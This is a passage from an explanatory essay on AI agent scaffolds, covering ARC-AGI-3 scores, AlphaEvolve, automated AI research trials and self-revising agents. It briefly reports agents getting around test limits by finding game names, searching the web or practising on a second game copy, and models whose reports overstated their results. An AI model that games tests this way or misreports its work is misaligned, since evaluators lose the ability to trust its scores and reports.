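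To find out how much a scaffold depends on its designers' knowledge of the games, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general scaffolds using only three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested them on all 25. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the Duke scaffold raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87, but that the model scored 0% on bp35 with and without the scaffold. ARC Prize concluded that performance on games the designers have seen doesn't carry over to unseen ones.

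These two results don't support such a strong conclusion. Neither tr87 nor bp35 was among the three development games. If the Duke team hadn't seen tr87, 97.1% is a remarkable score on an unfamiliar game. ARC Prize says scores across the two sets were either very high or very low, but gives figures only for these two games. The two results show that a scaffold can transfer well to one new game and fail completely on another.

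The Strands run later used Opus 5 with a scaffold based on the Duke team's design, and it completed bp35 along with everything else. This suggests that the obstacle in bp35 was at least partly the model.

The best other evidence that general scaffolds transfer is the provider adapter's 99.9% on the semi-private games, because OpenAI developed the settings for its ordinary products and the games were hidden. The offline competition is weaker evidence. Frozen systems reached over 70% on hidden games, but their scaffolds were built for this kind of game.

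Fox and colleagues tested their log on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. An agent played five games in a row in the same dungeon and could search the log of its earlier attempts. The score estimates how likely a human who got that far would be to win. With GPT-5.6, the best of the five attempts averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. With the open model Kimi K3, the averages were 11.3% and 5.1%. The log made little difference in the first game, when there were no earlier attempts to search. Models know NetHack's rules from their training data, so this is evidence about learning from experience more than about coping with a new kind of game.

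AVO moved further from its original task. NVIDIA first used it to speed up GPU kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips. In seven days the agent explored more than 500 ideas for one kind of kernel and kept 40 versions, the best of which beat an established competitor by up to 10.5%. The same agent then played ARC-AGI-3 through a new interface. The core of the scaffold transferred, but the interface used ideas from VISTA, and the test included only public games. Rodionov's earlier paper, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), calls the private set the decisive test of whether its tools are general.

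Another risk with public games is that the agent may find the answers. In early versions of Rodionov's test, the agent could discover a game's real name, search the web or open a second copy of the game to practise without using scored moves. Rodionov found a clear case of improper access and an apparent case of practising on a second copy. He blocked these routes in the later tests and excluded the earlier results.

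### Whose intelligence is it?

ARC Prize objects to specialised scaffolds because their scores can reflect the designers' intelligence. Someone who has studied the games can tell the model what to look for, which tools to use and when to stop exploring. The system then looks adaptable because a person adapted it to the games beforehand.

ARC Prize's replay of human solutions is an extreme example of this, since it needs no ability to learn. The leaderboard lists it as the "Human Intelligence Harness" with a score of 95.3%, although *ARC-AGI-3* gives the score as 100%.

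The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI published its July experiment, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He considered general settings that any customer can use fair, provided that the tester reports them and their cost.

Many scaffolds fall between these two categories, but comparing two agents gives an estimate of how much a designer's advice adds. Rodionov's original agent has a prompt of around 600 lines, with instructions for building and maintaining a simulator. The PRO-LONG prompt has about 30 lines. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 moves, Rodionov's agent scored 45.1% and PRO-LONG scored 41.2%. The roughly 570 extra lines, together with Rodionov's helper programs and additional agents, therefore added about four points, which is close to the uncertainty in PRO-LONG's average.

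Designers also contribute through their own trial and error. Tycho's developers asked the agents to note anything in the scaffold that got in their way, then read those notes after each run. They fixed problems such as blurry images, missing frames and unavailable software. They rejected requests for hints about the games, which makes the scaffold more general, but people still decided which complaints to act on and how.

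The objection also applies to the people who train models. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

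Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar games. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one weak result could be an isolated setback and that Opus 5 had improved on Witness overall. Both could be right, since the model may have become better at reasoning and also gained points from practice with the genre. These scores can't separate the two effects.

### How scaffolds move into models

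A technique that begins in a scaffold may later become part of the model. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. At first, the user or the surrounding software had to supply the prompt. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI developed the idea in internal projects called Q* and Strawberry and then released it as o1, a model that reasons in steps without such a prompt.

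The change greatly improved performance on unfamiliar puzzles. OpenAI's next such model, o3, scored 75.7% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in December 2024, and 87.5% with far more computation. GPT-4o had scored 5%. Chollet, quoted by Willison (2024), said o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way that no earlier GPT model could. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity.

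A loop with a verifier can produce the training data for this kind of change. The scaffold makes many attempts, the verifier picks out those that worked, and developers train the model on the reasoning behind them. The model can then often complete in one attempt tasks that used to take a prompt and several retries. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a version in which a model generates grid puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and trains on its successful reasoning, possibly for millions of puzzles.

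In the same paper, ARC Prize predicted that the best ideas from ARC-AGI-3 scaffolds would also end up in commercial models. Within months, GPT-6 Astra was keeping the kind of precise notes about objects and rules that Schema's designers had to ask for. Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it learned this from scaffold transcripts or from more general training.

Companies build other techniques into their services without training them into the model's weights. Compaction and retained reasoning, for example, are now settings that a customer can switch on. ARC Prize says that a commercial model may also use tools that outside testers can't see. When those testers measure "the model alone", they are measuring the company's service, which may already include a scaffold.

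### Block's lookup-table machine

The complaint about borrowed intelligence is older than language models. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a sensible conversation by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that fits into, say, an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Block concluded that the machine isn't intelligent and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. On his view, whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour.

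ARC Prize's replay of human solutions is a small, working version of Block's machine. It works because the games are deterministic and people have already solved them. A table for every possible game could not be built, because a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours can show about 10^4,932 different screens and the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. This doesn't refute Block, whose argument is about what intelligence means and not about what anyone could build. But a system that succeeds at games nobody prepared it for can't be using a complete table.

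Whether a system adapts is a separate question from where its intelligence comes from. Suppose the impossible table existed and someone connected it to a new game. It would try a few moves, appear to discover the rules and finish the level. Block would still deny that it was intelligent, but anyone predicting its behaviour would have to expect it to cope with unfamiliar situations. Similarly, a frozen model in a good scaffold can learn a game that was absent from its training data and unknown to its designers, even though its intelligence may come largely from both.

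## Does the method work outside puzzles?

ARC Prize tests models on puzzles and games that people have already solved. Research problems may not have a solution, but in parts of mathematics and engineering a computer can still score a proposed answer exactly, and a search loop needs little more than that to start.

### Evolving programs at Google DeepMind

One circle-packing problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that none overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. A good arrangement is hard to find, but a computer can check one instantly.

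AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, tackles such problems by evolving computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, explain that a person supplies a starting program, which can be crude, and an evaluator, which is code that returns a score. For the circles, the evaluator can reject any arrangement with an overlap and otherwise return the sum of the radii. The system then repeats these steps:

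1. It picks a program to improve from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt.
3. A language model proposes edits to the chosen program.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores the result. Quick tests come first, so only promising candidates reach the expensive ones.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score.

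Selection happens in the first step, where the database favours high-scoring programs but, like Berman's search on the ARC puzzles, also keeps the candidates diverse. The language models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which produced many quick suggestions, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro, which produced fewer but better ones. On the circle problem, AlphaEvolve raised the best known sum from 2.6340 to 2.6358.

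DeepMind's earlier system FunSearch worked in a similar way, but it evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, used millions of samples from small models and did not benefit from larger ones. AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of samples and does better with stronger models. Its prompts also contain much more feedback and background, so the reduction in samples can't be attributed to the model alone.

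### Saving one multiplication

AlphaEvolve's best-known discovery concerns matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices by the school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 grid of 2 × 2 matrices, so using Strassen's method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

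AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. Novikov and colleagues point out that methods using fewer than 49 already existed, but those fail when the entries are themselves matrices. Because AlphaEvolve's method still works in that case, it can be applied repeatedly to larger matrices, and the saving grows with size. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, which divide into five levels of 4 × 4 blocks, it uses about 10% fewer multiplications than a 49-multiplication method. The saving disappears for matrices of real numbers, because one complex multiplication takes at least three real ones.

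AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that searched for it, not by having the language model guess it. Mathematicians can describe any such method as a way to break a certain three-dimensional table of numbers into simple pieces, with one multiplication per piece. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a standard program that looks for these pieces by gradually adjusting numbers. Over 15 rounds of edits, the program gained random noise to help it explore, a different way of choosing its starting numbers, and a penalty that pushed the numbers towards whole and half values. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications that version achieved and how often it did so.

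The model therefore searched for a better search program, which in turn searched for the numbers. Noise and penalties are familiar tools in machine learning, and the model's training data surely covered them. Combining this crystallized knowledge with an exact test led to a previously unknown result.

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer for about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%. They also used it to find a better rule for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. The evaluator was a simulation of past workloads, so the team also tested the rule on recent data that the search hadn't used, and measured its effect again after introducing it. The rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

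### Does the evolution matter?

To see which parts of AlphaEvolve mattered, Novikov and colleagues removed them one at a time. One version always gave the model the original program instead of the best ones so far. Others left background information out of the prompt, let the model edit only one part of the program, or used only a small model. Each change made the results clearly worse. The paper gives only curves averaged over three runs, without exact figures, so it is hard to say how much each part contributes.

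*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares evolution with two much simpler methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's problems. The evolution method is ShinkaEvolve, a similar open system, because AlphaEvolve's code isn't public. The simpler of the other two methods asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The second works in rounds and shows the model earlier programs that ran successfully, chosen at random regardless of score. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem and used models from the Gemini 2.5 family.

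Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six. The researchers ran ShinkaEvolve only once per problem, so some of these results may be due to chance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes another evolutionary system, which beat ShinkaEvolve and a third system on six of nine problems with matched budgets, so ShinkaEvolve may not be the strongest evolutionary system to compare sampling against.

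The two simple sampling methods also fell far short of AlphaEvolve on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, one more than the previous record, while both simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve reached 402. Gideoni and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve probably had a larger budget and more expert knowledge in its instructions.

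That expert knowledge can make a large difference. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for the circle problem contains hints, such as placing larger circles near the centre. The system reached its best known result in all three runs with that prompt, compared with one run out of three with a plain prompt.

How people state a problem can matter even more. For one problem in analysis, where lower numbers are better, AlphaEvolve had improved the record from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three methods in the comparison also reached 0.3521. After Gideoni and colleagues restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement roughly 20 times as large as the one from search alone.

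Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve have had similar experiences. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which covers 67 problems, reports that a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem can decide whether the system finds an improvement or gets stuck. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, reports that they spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that steered it towards valid solutions. In these projects, the search adapted its programs to an evaluator that people tailored to the problem.

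### Four thousand problems, mostly one prompt each

In October 2026 OpenAI took a much simpler approach. It gave an unreleased model about 4,000 mathematics problems, mostly with one prompt per problem, as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The company published solutions or progress on 372 of them (about 9%).

Many of these problems call for a proof, which is hard to evolve step by step. An arrangement of circles can be slightly better than the last one, so its score can guide the search. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so a nearly complete proof may get the same result as a hopeless one. The model presumably tried ideas, noticed dead ends and changed direction largely within its own reasoning.

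We can't tell from the number of prompts how much computation each answer took, or whether OpenAI's service already included a scaffold. Still, nobody had to write an evaluator and a starting program for each problem, which AlphaEvolve's users must do.

The papers still needed checking. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. When a model succeeds on one problem in eleven, someone also has to find the successes, and a proof checker makes that far easier. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check.

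Some of the work was also original. On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous statement about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, judged the proof's construction to be completely new.

### Can a model check its own plans?

A model that searches inside its own reasoning also has to judge its own attempts, and in 2024 there was good evidence that models did this badly. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks*, Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on arithmetic puzzles, map-colouring problems and planning tasks such as rearranging stacks of blocks. Its performance generally collapsed when it criticised and revised its own answers,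 but rose considerably when a reliable external program checked them.

GPT-4 kept most of the benefit when the program rejected wrong answers without detailed criticism and the scaffold prompted the model again. The loop was closer to guessing and checking than to learning from mistakes. A model that rejects good plans or accepts bad ones can't filter its own guesses this way.

Reasoning models soon weakened the case for an external checker. In a follow-up later that year, the same three researchers tested o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of a standard set of block problems without a checker. They also tested it on disguised problems that keep the same rules but rename the terms, so that picking up a block becomes "attack". It solved 52.8% of these, whereas no earlier language model had reached 5%.

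In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp found that GPT-5 solved about as many planning tasks as LAMA, a conventional planning program. All the language models they tested did worse when the tasks used meaningless names, though the drop was smaller than in earlier studies. The general claim that language models can't plan without outside help is out of date, but an external checker is still useful because it can guarantee that a plan follows the stated rules.

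### Choosing experiments better than the experts

A mathematical proof or a plan for moving blocks is either right or wrong, but in most research it is harder to tell whether an idea is good. ARC Prize claimed in December 2025 that AI can reliably automate a task if the underlying model knows enough about the field and the task provides feedback that can be verified. Several experiments in 2026 tested how well AI does AI research with different amounts of this knowledge and feedback.

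*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores models on eight tasks, including choosing training data and improving small models. The model under test designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for everyone, writes and runs the code. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one powerful graphics chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions and used the best human attempt at each task for comparison.

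The study measured how efficiently a model uses its experiments. If an expert takes 20 hours of computing to reach some score and a model takes 10, the model is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

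The scaffold seems to have played a smaller part. One variant had Claude Opus 5 keep thinking while its experiments ran instead of waiting. The model became about 1.4 times as efficient, but the confidence interval includes no improvement. Letting a single agent both design and program the experiments made no clear difference either.

Neither the models nor the experts invented anything fundamentally new, and combining known methods skillfully was enough to win here. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature, and it found none with a component that was new to the field. Most of the better ones combined known methods. Of the human submissions, 72% were combinations, 20% were tuned versions of existing recipes, and 8% changed part of a known method.

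The experts were still better at accounting for chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

The researchers also hid the scoring method on four of the tasks. Opus 5's efficiency fell from 1.12 times that of the experts to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see their scores. The models built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 5 often used public data that resembled what it expected in the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside part of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. A capable model can therefore partly replace a missing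 verifier, but it also needs knowledge of the field.

### A score without a recipe

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that demands more originality. Models had to invent a training method that improved performance as much as one that human researchers had published in a recent paper, which the models had never seen. In the published method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The models being tested had a clear goal because they could run experiments and measure the improvement.

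GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both models' reports overstated the results. Two newer models that already had information about the human method did better, but neither fully matched its gain.

The comparison puts the models at a disadvantage because Epoch AI chose a human method that had worked, and nobody counted the human ideas that failed before it. A human researcher's typical week of work might not have produced 15% of that gain either. The result also covers only one method.

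Prime Intellect saw a similar lack of new methods when it had newer models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, work on a research task that gave quick, clear scores. Agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to find new ideas, perhaps because they concentrated on solutions that people had already submitted. This time Prime Intellect cut off the models' internet access, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

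### Six days, $3,000 and two rejections

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score altogether. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, which had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. One question was about the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the character of the data given to a certain kind of model. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work.

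The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, and extra money for experiments. They ran hundreds of experiments and did all the engineering without human help, except with one bug in the scaffold. But both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents began with sensible ideas, similar to those the original authors had first tried. But the agents gave up on ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no method of the kind it was looking for would work. One reviewer called that conclusion "a huge leap". Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model calls.

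Another copy of the model reviewed each draft as a conference referee would, and in about 15 rounds it never recommended acceptance. It identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked examples. The agents responded by adding qualifications and making smaller claims instead of starting again with a better experiment. Kirgis and colleagues see a possible gap between the model's ability to judge research and its ability to produce it, but they can't tell from two bad papers whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

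To check whether the scaffold was at fault, they repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. That agent found better data but failed in most of the same ways. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left when it started writing the paper.

Two questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The team also discloses that some of its members were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), three of four attempts at automated research also failed. One recurring problem was a bias towards defaults from the training data. The fourth attempt produced a paper that was accepted at a small venue that required AI authors.

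These failures may not last long. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported fast progress in the abilities that matter for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them.

### Are knowledge and feedback enough?

TasteVal is good evidence for ARC Prize's claim. Its tasks rewarded combinations of known methods, the score was clear, and the best model beat the experts. Epoch AI's results support the claim less clearly. The two newer models had knowledge of the human method and could measure their progress, but still fell short. Knowledge that a method exists may not include knowledge of how to make it work. If so, "sufficient knowledge" is a more demanding condition than it sounds.

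The condition is also hard to test, because a model's success can always be explained by saying that its training covered the necessary knowledge, and its failure by saying that something was missing. In the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, the model presumably knew much of the relevant mathematics, but by Moshkovitz's account the central construction was new. If knowing the field counts as coverage even when the key idea is missing, the condition rules out very little.

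Exact feedback helps a great deal, but it doesn't seem necessary. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score, Opus 5 made a rough substitute and kept about half of its efficiency. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had imperfect but useful criticism and made little use of it. They lacked, among other things, the judgment to tell which criticism was fatal and to abandon days of work because of it. An exact score makes that decision easier, because a loop can discard a failed program without determining why it failed.

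Even where the claim holds, someone has to provide the feedback. ARC Prize calls collecting knowledge and building verifiers expensive, specialised work, and AlphaEvolve's users spent months on it. Each new problem in mathematics needs less of this work, because the same proof checker can judge any proof written in its language.

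## Can these systems keep what they learn and build their own scaffolds?

Most of the agents described so far start each new task without what they learned on the last one. A scaffold could save those lessons, and it could also let the model rewrite the scaffold itself. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes such changes by describing an agent with two quantities, the model's weights θ and the state s, which is everything the agent stores outside the weights. If θ stays the same, anything the agent learns must be a change in s.

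In the online shop example, a fix for ordinary orders broke gift cards. The agent can learn from this within the task as long as the scaffold keeps the error message until the job is done. To use the lesson in later tasks, the agent has to save a note that outlasts this one, such as "gift cards use the same code as ordinary orders". When someone wants a discount on large orders a month later, it also has to find that note and see that it applies.

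An agent can go further and change how it learns. For example, it might edit its own instructions so that, after every failed check, it looks for other code with the same fault and records what it finds. It needs permission to edit the scaffold and a way to test whether the new version is better, and it should be able to restore the old one. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a scaffold that keeps old versions of its notes, facts, skills and subagents (helpers with narrow jobs), along with the reason for each edit, so that it can undo bad edits.

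### Keeping everything

PRO-LONG, the Duke scaffold, keeps everything in its log, which raised GPT-5.5's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 24% to 41%. Faisal reports that Fox and co-authors won first place in the ARC Prize 2026 paper track, which drew 708 submissions.

Most memory systems save a summary, which is easy to search but may omit a detail that matters later. Suppose an agent records at move 40 that a door is shut, but not that a lamp was lit. If at move 300 it needs to test whether lamps control doors, the evidence is gone. With a complete log, it could write a few lines of code to find every frame with a lit lamp and check the doors.

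In g50t, a game in which "ghosts" repeat the player's earlier paths, Fox and colleagues recorded logs of more than 320,000 lines. The model never reads the whole log. It might search for the moves that changed the score, or run a script that replays every recorded move through the model's own simulation of the game and reports any mismatch.

Two further tests show how much the agent relies on the log. Fox and colleagues made the scaffold compact the conversation at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, which left far less in the model's context. With the log, GPT-5.5 scored 44.3%, no worse than before, but the agent without a log did worse. They also deleted the agent's own files after every call to the model. This barely changed the score with the log (41.2% to 40.7%), but lowered it from 24.0% to 19.9% without the log. At least in these games, an agent with a complete record gains almost nothing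 from its own notes.

As with Retrodict, the scoring rule favours this approach because checking an idea against the log uses no moves. Rereading the whole log would be less attractive where computing time is scarce and experiments are easy to run.

In PRO-LONG, ARC Prize saw GPT-6 Astra build its own tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a maze solver to find routes. It then wrote a combat solver that included the rules for fighting guards, and a patrol solver that modelled where the patrols would move. A fourth script compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. For more complicated games, Astra wrote what amounted to small software libraries.

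Building these tools is a form of learning within a task. In Fox and colleagues' set-up, every ARC game begins with a fresh session and an empty workspace, so an agent that wrote a maze solver in one game has to write another if a later game contains a maze.

### Lessons for the next task

In the NetHack test, PRO-LONG does keep its log between games, which roughly doubled the best score over a series of five. The improvement sometimes came late, as with Kimi K3, whose best result in any series rose from 12.6% to 37.9% in the fourth and fifth games. But the games in a series share one dungeon, so an agent that remembers where the stairs are will do better next time even if it hasn't become a better player. We can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement came from remembering the dungeon and how much from better play.

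When Voyager, a 2023 agent that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft, wrote a program that worked, such as one for crafting a tool, it saved the program in a skill library with a short description. Later it could look up programs whose descriptions matched its current task and combine them into larger ones. It could also take the library into a new Minecraft world. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that Voyager, like similar systems, is limited because it never rewrites the procedure it uses to improve.

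Lessons can also be stored as written advice. ReHarness, which Meta researchers describe in *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), saves reflections on its past tasks and retrieves the relevant ones for each new task. After the task, it works out what those reflections should have contained and corrects them. In the online shop, a note that prices include tax might be right until the shop starts selling abroad. ReHarness would then revise that note, whereas most memory systems would add a second one.

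The tasks arrive in a stream, and ReHarness can't practise on old ones or use separate data to tune itself, so each score comes from a task that is new to it. It consistently beat other memory methods on three benchmarks with three different models. It also beat agents that only kept the raw record. This is compatible with Fox and colleagues' apparently contrary result, because within one game any detail may matter later and code can find it. Most details never matter again across many tasks, so a general lesson is more useful there. ReHarness is evidence that such lessons help with new tasks from the same stream, though a new kind of task would be a harder test.

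### A program that rewrites itself

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program, the Gödel machine, that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Nobody can prove such things about a coding agent in practice. A new search tool might help one model and confuse another. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple agent, made of a frozen model, a command line and a file editor, and then repeats a cycle:

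1. A fixed outer program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours high scores and agents with few descendants so far.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The outer program tries the new agent on ten coding tasks. If the agent can still edit code, it gets 50 more on SWE-bench Verified, and the most promising agents get 200 in all.
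5. Any agent that still works and can still edit code goes into the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

This resembles AlphaEvolve, except that the program revises itself. After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The revisions let the agents view selected lines instead of whole files, replace a short piece of text without rewriting the rest, and make several attempts and have a model choose the best.

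Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with the original agent making every edit, so the editor never improved. Progress was good at first but soon slowed. A search without the archive, which always built on the latest agent, did worse because one bad edit held back every later version. In the full run on SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

Searching for a high score makes the winner look better than it is. The best Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. An agent that can solve 30% of all tasks could score from about 17% to 43% on a sample of 50 by chance, and the search selects lucky agents along with good ones.

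Even so, the improvements weren't tied to one model or test. Zhang and colleagues put other models into the best SWE-bench agent, and also moved the agents between benchmarks:

| Test | Original agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| Polyglot, after evolving on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, after evolving on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |

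The result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the most striking. The first scaffold must have kept the model from doing most of what it could do. But the last row shows that lessons from Polyglot, where most tasks involve a single file, helped much less on bugs that may span several files.

A run took about two weeks. The method also assumes that the best coder is the best at improving coders. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), drops this assumption and guides the search by how productive all of an agent's descendants look together. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, skips the long search and builds its tools while it works on a bug. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Live-SWE-Agent scored 77.4% on SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro.

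### Revising the scaffold in the middle of a game

The Darwin Gödel Machine can test a new version of its agent on the same tasks as the old one, but an agent halfway through a long job often can't start again. Continual Harness is a scaffold for that situation. It grew out of an experiment in which Gemini models played Pokémon on a livestream. People watched where the models got stuck and rewrote the scaffold by hand. With this help, the models finished three Pokémon games in 2025.

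*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaced those people with a "Refiner", another call to the same model. At regular intervals, the Refiner reads the recent play and looks for problems, such as walking in circles, failed tool calls or no progress toward a goal. It then edits the agent's instructions, subagents, skills and memories, and the game continues from the same point.

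In Pokémon Emerald, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached all 31 milestones this way at a median cost of $130. With a bare scaffold, it reached 98% of them for $215. At the start of a run, the best of the agent's own route-finding programs took nearly 50% more steps than the shortest possible route, but soon less than 10% more. The system closed most of the gap in button presses between the bare scaffold and one that experts had built by hand. The remaining gap was largest in battles and in gyms with a lot of dialogue.

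Developers can also train the model on the same data. Karten and colleagues had a stronger Gemini model replace the poor decisions in the open model Gemma-4's play, then trained Gemma-4 on the corrected play. The trained model made progress in Pokémon Red that the untrained model never made. Frieder's competition system records every session in a form suitable for later training. So a lesson first stored in the state s can end up in the weights θ, and a deployed model's weights may stay fixed only until its next version.

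Karten's later post, also titled *Continual Harness*, describes a run on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The run scored 20.54% and cost $774. Skills that the agent had worked out and saved earlier in the game produced 62% of its moves.

Hermes, another agent that can save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model for $5,674. It ran code constantly but used only 0.07% of its tool calls to save anything, and it kept rewriting scripts it had already written. Karten adds that, on the levels each agent finished, Continual Harness needed 1.48 times as many moves as the human baseline and Hermes needed 15.3 times as many. The scores are a fairer comparison than these move counts, because Continual Harness ended a game once a level took more than five times the baseline, while Hermes could play on to 10,000 moves. The average for Hermes therefore includes slow successes that the cutoff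 ruled out for Continual Harness.

Self-revision does not guarantee a good result. On ARC Prize's community leaderboard, the Duke team's much simpler Read-Grep-Bash Agent scores more than twice as high as the self-revising system, though the difference may be due to the choice of model.

### Bad lessons and unused ones

During the livestreamed Pokémon run, the agent was trying to fly to the Power Plant. It wrote a tool to work the menu and saved an instruction to itself to "trust its output". To run the tool, it had to put the word "tool" in its list of buttons. It put "Down" instead, so the scaffold ignored the tool and pressed Down. The agent treated this as the tool's output and sent the same request 842 times.

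The episode lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, and throughout it the agent wrote in its reasoning that it was mindful of confirmation bias. The Power Plant isn't on the flight menu, but the agent concluded this only when the cursor had gone through every city and returned to the town where it started.

Unlike other mistakes, one that an agent saves to its notes outlasts the task and the context window. It comes back every time the agent reads the notes, with nothing to mark it as a guess. For ARC-AGI-3, Karten's team therefore gave every memory a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed). The ratings help only if the model rates its evidence accurately, and the agent at the Power Plant would presumably have given its new tool a high rating. Karten still lists misleading evidence as an unsolved problem.

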